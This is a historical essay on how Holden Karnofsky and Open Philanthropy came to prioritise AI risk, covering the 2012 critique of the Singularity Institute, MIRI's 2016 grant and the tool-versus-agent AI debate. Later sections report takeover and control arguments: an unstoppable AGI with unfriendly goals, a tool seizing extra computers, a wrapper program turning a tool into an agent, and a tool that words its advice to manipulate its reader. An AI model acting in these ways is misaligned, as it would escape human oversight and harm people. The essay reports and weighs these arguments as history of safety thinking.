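# How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy went from doubting AI risk to prioritising it

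## The organisations, the people and the question

GiveWell is an American charity evaluator, and Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that began as a GiveWell project. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both. In 2012 he argued publicly against giving money to the Singularity Institute, then the main organisation working on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2016 he announced that Open Philanthropy would make those risks a major priority.

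Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped its founding donors give away more than $4 billion across all its causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) counts AI safety among its achievements, as a field it "jumpstarted" with funding from 2015 onwards. This is the funder's own assessment, but it suggests how much the change of mind mattered. Karnofsky wrote at length in public throughout those years, so readers can check his later recollections against what he wrote at the time.

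### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

GiveWell started with eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to donate and researched charities in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they found little public information about whether charities' work succeeded, and the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the eight, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made GiveWell a full-time project.

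They looked for charities whose programmes had good evidence behind them, did a lot of good per dollar and could grow. Most of the charities they found worked in global health. At the end of 2011 GiveWell's top two recommendations were the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which supports treatment for parasitic worms.

In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) named two limits of this way of working. GiveWell declared its areas of focus in advance and disqualified charities outside them. It also had to recommend a charity without knowing how much money would follow, so it could only pick organisations able to use almost any sum.

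Work on AI risk could not qualify under those rules, so GiveWell had no means of acting on Karnofsky's views about AI before 2011, whatever they were. In July 2010, a reader commented on GiveWell's blog that its standard methodology did not suit the problem of "friendly" AI. Karnofsky agreed and replied that the methodology was still a work in progress.

GiveWell Labs, which opened on 8 September 2011, dropped both restrictions. It would consider any giving opportunity in any sector, with about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had committed in advance. Four days later, in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) gave two reasons for the move. First, GiveWell had been unable to recommend some groups that might have offered an excellent project if a single funder had paid for all of it. Second, most of the money GiveWell influenced came from large donors,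 while its existing research suited people giving less than $1 million a year. He acknowledged that the more kinds of project GiveWell considered, the harder it would be to judge them by consistent principles and not on a whim.

Neither announcement mentions AI, but Karnofsky later recalled that planning for GiveWell Labs was probably one reason he began to think harder about the Singularity Institute in 2011. He did so mostly in his own time, according to his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

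GiveWell soon attracted large donors. Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, created the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, aiming to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Their first gifts through GiveWell were conventional. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, Tuna announced $500,000 for the malaria charity and $250,000 for the one treating worms. In June 2012, Karnofsky wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations planned to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. Each kept full legal authority over its own money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the relationship as "unusually close".

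On 20 August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and that the work was becoming "something extremely different" from GiveWell's search for evidence-backed charities. At first the new name was only a brand, and the staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures.

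Open Philanthropy became a separate company on 1 June 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) compared its approach with GiveWell's. GiveWell recommended evidence-backed, cost-effective and scalable charities to donors of all sizes. Open Philanthropy advised a few very rich donors and looked for causes that were important (much was at stake), neglected (others were doing little about them) and tractable (extra money could help). It was also comfortable with "debatable judgment calls", which would include AI risk.

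Both organisations still exist. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's, according to a page GiveWell updated in December 2025 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025.

Karnofsky is central to this story because Open Philanthropy's leaders designed it so that key individuals, including him, would have major influence over the choice of causes and grants. He wrote in the 2016 account that changes in how he saw the world should therefore matter to its strategy, much as they would at a hedge fund.

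### The Singularity Institute

According to MIRI's account of its history, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would entail greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Institute turned to the question of how to make such a system safe, which he called the "Friendly AI" problem.

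From about 2006 to 2012 the Institute put most of its effort into building communities of people interested in threats to humanity's survival and of people interested in reasoning better, many of whom gathered on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. At the end of 2012 it handed the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) presented the new name as a sign of its shift towards technical research, and said its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society".

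### What Karnofsky doubted in 2010

Karnofsky first met people from this circle in 2007, the year he started GiveWell. Readers later asked him several times what he thought of donating to the Institute, and he answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post of 29 June. He said he knew the subject only from the two blogs and from talking to the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. On that basis he believed there were "enormous risks and upsides" in AI, and thought it a shame that many people laughed off serious discussion of them. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He meant to learn more, and was open to changing his mind in either direction. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he still held these views, he reaffirmed all three points.

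So "sceptic" is a loose word for him. When he rejected the Institute in 2012, four years before he embraced its cause, his doubts were about what it could do with a donor's money. He did not think AI harmless or the whole subject silly.

They were also about its particular account of the danger. The problem, later called value alignment, is how to give a powerful AI system objectives that match what people want. Karnofsky recalled in 2016 that he had seen no reason to assume a powerful system would be friendly. But he had felt unqualified to judge the Institute's case, and took the lack of expert support as a sign that strong counterarguments existed somewhere. He wrote that he came to feel value alignment was a real risk only by early 2015. The general concession in 2010 that AI carries enormous risks therefore did not imply belief in this one, since someone might say the same of any very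 powerful technology.

### Four terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half covers disasters that people survive, such as a lasting global tyranny. Karnofsky admitted that in his early years he had taken the term to mean only extinction.

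Open Philanthropy preferred the term "global catastrophic risks" for risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. In October 2014, Karnofsky (2014) listed biosecurity and geoengineering as the leading candidates in this category in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, and AI as one of several causes his staff were still investigating.

The astronomical waste argument comes from a five-page essay by Bostrom. The future could hold vastly more people than are alive now. If each of them counts as much as a living person, even slightly reducing the chance of losing that future outweighs almost anything a donor could do for people alive today. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest expected total of wellbeing, can simply aim to minimise existential risk. Karnofsky tried such arguments on his friends, who generally felt that the arguments "seem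 crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

Longtermism is the broader view that effects on the far future should be a key moral priority today. A longtermist need not be a utilitarian or accept Bostrom's conclusion. The word came into use only after 2016, so Karnofsky could not have used it to describe his position then, though people now call the 2016 decision longtermist.

### Three kinds of premise

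Any decision to fund work on AI risk rests on moral, empirical and methodological premises. Karnofsky touched on all three kinds in August 2010, in the comments under his blog post, after a reader named Paul Crowley raised a version of the astronomical waste argument.

The moral premise is about how much future people count. Two years before his critique of the Institute, Karnofsky replied that he was not a strict utilitarian but "definitely" valued future generations. He thought a project that cut the odds of a major planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of investment.

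The empirical premises concern when very powerful AI systems might arrive, how dangerous they would be, and whether anyone can do something useful about the danger in advance. Karnofsky's doubts in 2010 were mostly about the last of these. He had discussed many proposals for reducing existential risk directly, and was not convinced that any of them would improve humanity's odds of survival by a worthwhile amount. To meet his standard, a proposal had to do more for survival than everyday good works, which add to the wealth and skills that humanity can bring to any problem.

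It also had to avoid what he called Pascal's mugging, an argument for acting because the stakes are vast, however tiny or unsupported the probability. How to treat such arguments is a question of method, as is what to infer when experts are silent or when a short chain of logic leads to a startling conclusion. Karnofsky complained that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good almost regardless of the facts about the world, the proposals or the people carrying them out. He had more trust in projects with results in the short or medium term, because people could use those results to correct mistakes.

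Nick Beckstead, who would join Karnofsky's staff at the end of 2014, pressed him on Pascal's mugging. Beckstead pointed out that people vote even though the chance of casting the deciding vote may be one in 10 million, and nobody calls that a mugging. Karnofsky answered that small probabilities did not trouble him in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were highly confident in the figures. He objected to cases where he knew only that the probability seemed very low.

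In that exchange, Beckstead considered an effort with a one in 10 million chance of lowering existential risk by 1%. On average it would lower the risk by one in a billion, which he thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve. With about 7 billion people alive in 2010, that would save roughly seven lives, counting only people alive then. The same money given to a good malaria charity could well save more. The AI donation would do better than the malaria donation if we also counted future people, which makes the stakes enormous at the same odds, or if the odds were much higher. An effort a thousand times likelier to work would save 7,000 living people on average, so the case for it wouldn't depend on future people.

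A funder can therefore come to prioritise AI risk because its moral views changed or because its factual beliefs changed, and the grants will look the same. We cannot tell which happened at Open Philanthropy just from the fact that it made AI a priority in 2016.

### The test

The question for each document and decision in the following chapters is which premise would have blocked the 2016 decision if Karnofsky had still held his 2012 view of it. To test a premise, we take his reasons as they stood in 2016 and change only that premise back to his 2012 view. If AI risk would then no longer be a major priority, the change in that premise was necessary for the decision; otherwise, it was not. A necessary change may not have been sufficient, since more than one premise may block the decision.

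The test is cruder than it sounds because the premises depend on one another. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his changes of view had partly driven each other. If he had kept treating experts' silence as a sign of hidden counterarguments, he probably would not have reached his 2016 estimate of the danger either, so restoring the first premise would probably restore the second too. His account is also a recollection, hedged with phrases like "as I recall". Where it conflicts with something he wrote at the time, the older text is better evidence of what he thought then.

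The test also misses premises that did not change. If Karnofsky valued future generations as much in 2012 as he did in 2016, that value cannot explain why he changed course, but the decision may still have depended on it. A stronger check is to remove the far future from the 2016 case and see whether the remaining reasons still support the decision.

### Timeline, 2007 to 2016

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
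| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell; Karnofsky first hears the Singularity Institute's ideas |
| June 2010 | Karnofsky grants "enormous risks and upsides" from AI but does not recommend the Institute |
| September 2011 | GiveWell Labs opens |
| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his critique of the Institute; in June, GiveWell and Good Ventures announce their partnership |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
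| January 2014 | GiveWell Labs begins a brief investigation of AI risk |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI |
| August 2014 | GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project |
| October 2014 | AI still ranks behind biosecurity and geoengineering |
| Early 2015 | After a conference on AI risk, Karnofsky concludes that his earlier view was wrong |
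| 2015 | Open Philanthropy decides to help fund AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority |
| Later in 2016 | Karnofsky publishes his account of how his views changed |

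## The 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

In his June 2010 post on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky promised to explain more thoroughly why he did not recommend the Singularity Institute. He did so in May 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he published on Less Wrong, where many of the Institute's supporters would read it. GiveWell Labs was open by then, so GiveWell could no longer answer enquiries about the Institute by saying it was outside GiveWell's scope.

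GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the Institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments. Tuna, Hassenfeld and Beckstead commented on a draft, as did Dario Amodei, who later advised Open Philanthropy on AI research. Karnofsky argued first that the Institute's reasoning about AI was wrong, and then that the organisation was badly suited to its task even if the reasoning was right.

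### The argument he attributed to the Institute

Karnofsky set out his own impression of what the Institute believed, in six steps:

1. In the next 20 to 100 years, someone may create an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and will act to make that measure as high as possible.
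3. Its intelligence will give it the power to reshape the world for this purpose, and humans will not be able to stop it.
4. It is therefore crucial that the utility function fits reasonably well with what humans want. An AGI with a "Friendly" function would improve the world. One with an "Unfriendly" function would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. The function will be Unfriendly unless its designers take great care, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible.
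6. So someone must work out a theory of Friendliness before the first powerful AGI exists. They could then build a Friendly AGI themselves or give the theory to whoever does.

This argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps, but for a long time he thought he might have misunderstood it. After many conversations with the Institute's supporters, and with well-informed people who did not support it, he decided that nobody could dismiss his objections as a layman's mistakes. Although he later recalled feeling unqualified, by May 2012 he was confident enough to quantify his disagreement.

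He had three main objections. One was that the Institute ignored the difference between an AI that acts and an AI that only advises. This objection started a long dispute that needs its own chapter. He thought each of the other two was more than 90% likely to be correct.

### A Friendly AI would probably still end in catastrophe

Karnofsky imagined the Institute building an AGI with a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching the system on would be about as bad as launching an Unfriendly AI.

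He admitted he had no tight argument for this. He quoted a Less Wrong comment by Wei Dai, who compared the problem to cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove that a system is secure and then find a mistake in the proof or in their formal definition of security. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the risk. The programmers might implement their values perfectly and then discover that those values have terrible consequences. Or the utility function might be fine but the AGI's model of the world flawed, and nobody would notice until the system had changed its surroundings.

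His underlying intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see how it goes and correct it. He thought launching an all-powerful AGI based on a theory, without experimenting first, would be "the world's largest bet".

The 90% figure describes what Karnofsky expected if someone launched a very powerful AI agent, not how likely anyone was to launch one. In that scenario, he was more pessimistic than the Institute, which hoped that a good enough theory would prevent a catastrophe. His objection also assumes much of the argument it attacks. A small error in an AGI's goals can only be catastrophic if the AGI is very powerful and people can't stop it, which are the claims made in steps 3 to 5.

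So he did not reject the idea that powerful AI agents would be dangerous. In 2011 he had also told a supporter of the Institute that even an AGI that only gave advice would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because its user might gain control of the world.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, noticed that the two sides agreed on a lot. In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, published on 10 July 2012, he welcomed Karnofsky's view that Friendly AI was very hard and added more ways it could fail. For example, the AI's values might change for the worse as its understanding of the world changed, or no team of humans might be clever enough to build it. But he thought it was still better to try, because not trying would almost certainly produce an Unfriendly AI.

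If careful work succeeds 5% of the time, which is consistent with Karnofsky's figure, and careless work almost never succeeds, then careful work is enormously valuable, which supports Muehlhauser's position. Muehlhauser concluded that the objection counted against the Institute only if there was a safer way to build AGI. Karnofsky more or less granted this. He wrote that he had so far shown only that a theory of Friendliness could achieve a limited reduction in risk, and then proposed advice-giving AI as the safer way.

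### The distinction would probably not matter

The other figure is harder to reconcile with the 2016 decision. Karnofsky put the probability at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to look nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He thought the distinction mattered only if AI jumped suddenly to general intelligence, which he considered unlikely because specialised programs were already better than people at some tasks and the number of those tasks was growing.

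Karnofsky had tried out this reasoning a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, with Amodei on the call, and then argued by email for about six weeks. The published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains early versions of much of the 2012 post. On the call, Karnofsky compared the Institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he felt like a man with a terminal illness, for whom doing nothing was the worst option.

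Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone knew enough to make that comparison. He thought there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the steps that seemed likely to defuse it might set it off.

In the emails, Karnofsky said he expected the Institute's work to become obsolete. He thought people would build many powerful specialised AIs before anyone built an AGI. One of these might do philosophy at a superhuman level, and its users could then quickly reproduce everything the Institute had worked out and go far beyond it. Tallinn objected that Karnofsky needed to give a plausible account of how such a team would come about, not just postulate one. This was especially so because the developers of specialised AI whom Tallinn had met were usually unaware of the safety problem.

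In the 2012 post, Karnofsky also suggested that Friendliness might come built in. As far as he knew, the programmers of Watson, a quiz-playing computer, could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and the programmers of Siri, the phone assistant, judged it by how helpful it was. In ordinary software, making a program more intelligent and making it do what people want were often the same job, and he thought this might stay true of AGI.

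This passage doesn't quite match his 2016 recollection that he had seen no reason to assume a powerful system would be friendly, since in 2012 he gave one, though only as a possibility. Someone who expects the value alignment problem to disappear by itself has little reason to fund research on it, so this belief may well have had to change before 2016.

It would not have settled the matter alone, because a chance of up to 10% that the distinction matters is still large when the danger is human extinction. But if we also apply Karnofsky's pessimism about Friendly AI to those cases, the chance that a theory of Friendliness would both matter and work falls below 1%. Karnofsky did not do this calculation himself, and he refused to let enormous stakes make up for a tiny chance of success.

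Muehlhauser answered that Karnofsky had misunderstood what the Institute wanted to fund. Its proposed team would consist of specialists who could judge, among other things, which research was likely to remain useful as AI changed, rather than develop a single approach and hope that it stayed relevant. He also said that the case for the work did not depend on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes superhuman too fast for people to react. He gave a version with fewer assumptions: machines will eventually do most tasks, they won't necessarily do what we like, we can improve the odds that they will, and we should start now because the work may take a long time and few people are doing it.

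That argument is much easier to accept, but it supports AI safety work in general and gives no particular reason to fund the Institute. Karnofsky made a related point in the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. If the Institute had one narrow technical task, donors could check its results and compare it with rivals. With a broader mission, they had to rely more on the general quality of its staff, who therefore needed to be more impressive.

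### How soon, and how powerful

Karnofsky briefly listed several more familiar doubts about AI risk under "other objections". AGI might be too far off to matter yet, or other dangers might be closer. AGI might also be less powerful than the Institute thought. Even a very powerful Unfriendly AI might prefer to negotiate with people than to attack them. He pointed out that humans are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, yet have not managed it, and might well bargain with them if they could.

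His main disagreement with the Institute in 2012 was not about dates. If these doubts had been his only objections, he would have considered its scenario likely enough to be worth investing in.

The 2011 emails in Karnofsky and Tallinn support this reading. Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades and asked what Karnofsky meant by calling it very far in the future. Karnofsky replied that this estimate "doesn't sound unreasonable" and that he did not see it as a key disagreement. By "far" he had meant that many revolutionary specialised AIs would come first, even if AGI arrived within 20 years. Finding an estimate reasonable is weaker than holding it, but a later forecast of about the same size could not have changed his mind unless something else had changed too.

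### The case against the organisation

Karnofsky said he would be extremely wary of investing in the Institute even if he fully accepted its mission and saw no other group pursuing it. Unlike GiveWell's usual charities, the Institute was attempting something new, so he had to judge whether its people were likely to succeed, which he knew could look personal.

Karnofsky had read a very large proportion of the Institute's publications without finding a clear answer to his main objections, and he counted this against a group that aimed to raise awareness of AI risk. He also thought that its endorsements were weak for an organisation making such important claims, and that it had few achievements. He wanted the Institute to test itself by producing something that outsiders would recognise as impressive.

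He had suggested in 2011 that it develop a commercial product, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would bring in money and prestige and show whether its insights into AI were real. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn compared this to demanding that the cure for a terminal disease also be useful for something else. Muehlhauser thought a product would distract from the mission, but agreed that the Institute should test itself wherever it could get quick results.

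Karnofsky was especially bothered by what he saw as an unsupported belief among staff and supporters that they were more rational than other people. Supporters referred him to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on how to think well. Karnofsky had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he did not think they showed superior rationality, since someone can write good essays about basketball without being able to play. He would have been more convinced by successful businesses, prestigious awards or accumulated wealth. He feared that people who were overconfident in their reasoning would blame disagreement on their critics' failings instead of improving their own arguments.

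Muehlhauser called this a misunderstanding of the term. He said that in cognitive science, rationality predicts success in life only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars would help a person succeed more than being rational would. He thought the Institute's people were more rational than most. But he conceded that they, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the Institute's leaders had at many times been "pretty irrational" about running the organisation.

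He conceded more on other points. Before publication, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. He agreed that the endorsements were weak and said the Institute had not tried very hard to get better ones. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described phoning the Institute's advisers after he became executive director. Most said that nobody from the Institute had ever asked for their advice before. He had also introduced a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, which he wrote were all straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. In the same thread, Yudkowsky wrote that he himself had never had the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

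Karnofsky also observed that most of the Institute's effort seemed to go into blog posts, rationality training and popular writing, and little into a theory of Friendliness. Muehlhauser replied that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough mathematicians who cared about AI risk, so the Institute had first needed to build a community that could supply both.

Finally, someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Karnofsky thought losing more than a fifth of the budget showed a major failure of hiring or financial control, and that the Institute had not explained it properly. Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees had taken the money. The Institute had won court judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars so far. At least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked the accounts regularly.

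Readers commenting on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* remained uneasy, partly because no accountant had yet audited the Institute's books. Someone who had taken part in the decision to report the theft said the board did so despite expecting donors to punish the Institute for its honesty.

These concessions carry weight because they came from the people with the most to lose by making them. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's candour as a significant point in the Institute's favour. He also had a generally good impression of its new leaders, but thought they were too new for this to outweigh the Institute's record.

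### A promising cause without a charity to match

In the same post, Karnofsky called existential risk reduction "a fairly promising area for philanthropy". It was already on the working agenda for GiveWell Labs, and he planned to investigate it further. He was talking about threats to humanity in general and did not single out AI.

Karnofsky advised donors interested in this cause to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. He suggested they could include "existential risk" in the fund's name. He thought that withholding money would give the Institute a reason to improve and would probably serve its mission better than donating, though he accepted that the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the Institute would be easier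 than starting again, because it already had donors, staff and experience. He also warned that the charity running a donor-advised fund does not have to follow the donor's wishes.

Karnofsky said he was unlikely to think well of the Institute's work until he saw clear answers to his three objections or the Institute changed its positions, though more impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official responses from the Institute. By Muehlhauser's count, in the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, its responses came to 13,940 words. Karnofsky added that if he came to see the Institute as an outstanding opportunity, he would probably try to raise money for it himself.

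His reasons concerned AI, evidence and the organisation, and none of his conditions depended on how much future people count. He did not dispute that preventing human extinction was a worthy aim.

### The 2016 grant to MIRI

In October 2013, nine months after the Institute became MIRI, Karnofsky was still questioning Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about who was doing what (transcript in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

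In August 2016, three months after Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 for general support, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy wrote in a long explanation published alongside the grant that it had made the award despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

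The reservations came from a review much more thorough than anything Karnofsky had attempted in 2012. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, mostly on how an AI system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it cannot feasibly check. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers, including Amodei, reviewed the four results that had been written up. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered for safety. Dewey, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

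Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its main line of research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It was less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers disagreed with it. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one paper a clear exception. The total output was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because there was too little time for discussion. That prediction weakens the low ratings as evidence, although a group whose work was poor would have just as much reason to make it.

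Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought one could argue for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount it felt would best signal its attitude.

Some of the complaints from 2012 remained. Despite a great deal of effort to understand MIRI's core work, Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced of its value. It was concerned that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and almost no practical experience of machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or afraid to work on it.

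Open Philanthropy still gave the money, partly because it now considered AI risk "an outstanding cause" with few people working on it full-time. It therefore saw great value in supporting MIRI if its own low opinion of MIRI's research turned out to be wrong. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions for longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to increase the number and variety of researchers in the field, and hoped for better work from a new MIRI programme based on machine learning.

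The advisers and decision-makers also broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work in publicising and sharpening the value alignment problem. In 2016 Karnofsky's organisation rewarded MIRI for having drawn attention to it before almost anyone else. This was a complete reversal for Karnofsky, who in 2012 had thought it over 90% likely that the distinction at the heart of the problem would prove irrelevant.

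MIRI's larger grants came later. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 and another of $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* grant page. AI risk had already been a major priority for well over a year by October 2017, so a better opinion of MIRI's research cannot be why Open Philanthropy prioritised AI risk.

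## The dispute over tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky's other main objection in 2012 was that the Singularity Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. A powerful system could work out the best action and show it to a person instead of carrying it out. He called this a tool, and contrasted it with an agent, which acts on its own conclusions. He expected AGI to arrive as a tool. In that case the Institute was preparing for the wrong kind of AI, and by encouraging people to build Friendly agents it might be making a catastrophe more likely.

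### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Karnofsky's example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and traffic, and displays the one with the best score. The user can follow the route, change the settings and try again, or ignore it. Nothing in the design would lead the program to trick anyone.

He then defined two designs, agents and tools. Both first calculate, from a fixed set of data D, which action A would give the highest value of some parameter P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, reporting what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well.

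Karnofsky had described a tool AI in a few lines of code the year before, in his published emails with Tallinn. One function turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. A loop goes through every possible action, uses the data to predict its outcome, and keeps the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. The last line reports that action. He thought only the prediction function needed to do more than existing people and computers could.

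Supporters of the Institute had already discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. Karnofsky thought they meant either a hostile AI locked in a box or one whose designers had carefully given it the goal of being helpful, whereas his tool had no goals at all. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He accepted that a malicious owner could do terrible things with it.

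The objection rested on the premises that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, that software normally works as a tool, and that a tool could help people make agents safe.

### Can programmers separate advice from action?

Karnofsky believed that programmers could make nearly all modern software display its results instead of acting on them. Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on a television quiz show, but its programmers could just as easily have made it display a ranked list of answers. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence of any kind involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking one. Programmers could then leave out the instruction to act. He allowed for exceptions, such as a computer copy of a human mind that nobody understood, but thought a theory of Friendliness would be no use there either.

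Tallinn pointed out that if the two steps were easy to separate, someone could easily join them again by writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for what to do and then did it. He imagined one that kept querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a program would probably be easy, but he didn't expect sensible people to do it, any more than they would connect Google Maps to the steering of their cars.

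Tallinn also worried that a system trying to answer a very hard question might take over more computers to run the calculation. Karnofsky replied that prediction was a calculation on fixed data, like any other complicated formula. If more data would help, he said, the tool could recommend collecting it and explain why.

Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that its calculations would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all this below 10% simply because so many things had to be true, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. In 2012 Karnofsky made the same objection to the Institute's scenario, which he thought depended on too many assumptions.

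Yudkowsky responded to the objection on Less Wrong in 2012, arguing that neither step was as simple as it sounded. No program can run through every possible action. A computer can work out exactly what any sequence of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers still took about 30 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves and then to write a program that could solve every position in 20. A tool that outdid humanity on problems like this would need to do original research and write new code. Its plans would depend on how it searched as well as on what its user wanted.

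Explaining the plan is hard too. A chess computer's full explanation of a move would be a tree of billions of positions. A medical tool might recommend a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, and no human could check the claim by reading the reasoning. The tool must therefore leave most things out, and to do this well it needs a model of what people care about. In the comments, Yudkowsky gave the example of a plan to free up computer storage that would also delete everyone's music. If the tool's model didn't include the fact that people value music, it might not list the deletion as an effect.

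Designers might try to solve this by having the tool choose its words for their effect on the reader. But then the second step also maximises something, and Karnofsky's reason for not expecting manipulation no longer holds. This is perhaps Yudkowsky's most damaging point, because it applies even if nobody connects the tool to anything.

Karnofsky replied that drivers couldn't understand Google Maps' internal calculations either, but its developers had built a display that let people understand and check the results. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. He thought people would struggle to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out. Yudkowsky suggested training a neural network and then asking why it had classified something as it did. They could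 not settle in 2012 whether people would be able to understand how such systems reached their results, but this was a factual question that progress in AI could answer.

### Is software normally a tool?

Karnofsky thought people should expect AGI to be a tool because almost all existing software could run as one and usually did. Yudkowsky replied that people mostly notice the software that interacts with them. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's approval. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act by themselves. Engineers leave people out wherever the drawbacks of human advice outweigh its benefits. Yudkowsky observed that AI programmers were more excited by self-driving cars than by better maps.

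These examples show that plenty of software acts without human approval, but not that it has to. Karnofsky's argument depended only on the possibility of running such software as a tool. That possibility alone was not enough to support his forecast about what people would build.

His forecast also depended on how he thought people would create AGI. He told Tallinn that a program could learn chess by trial and error because programmers knew the rules and could simulate the game. A program learning general intelligence this way would seem to need a perfect simulation of the whole world, which he considered infeasible. He thought humans would more likely work out how their own minds make predictions, write the method down and run it on better hardware. Until then, people had created most useful superhuman programs, including chess programs, by working out the right algorithm themselves. If AGI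 were built the same way, its makers would understand its parts and could decide what to do with each.

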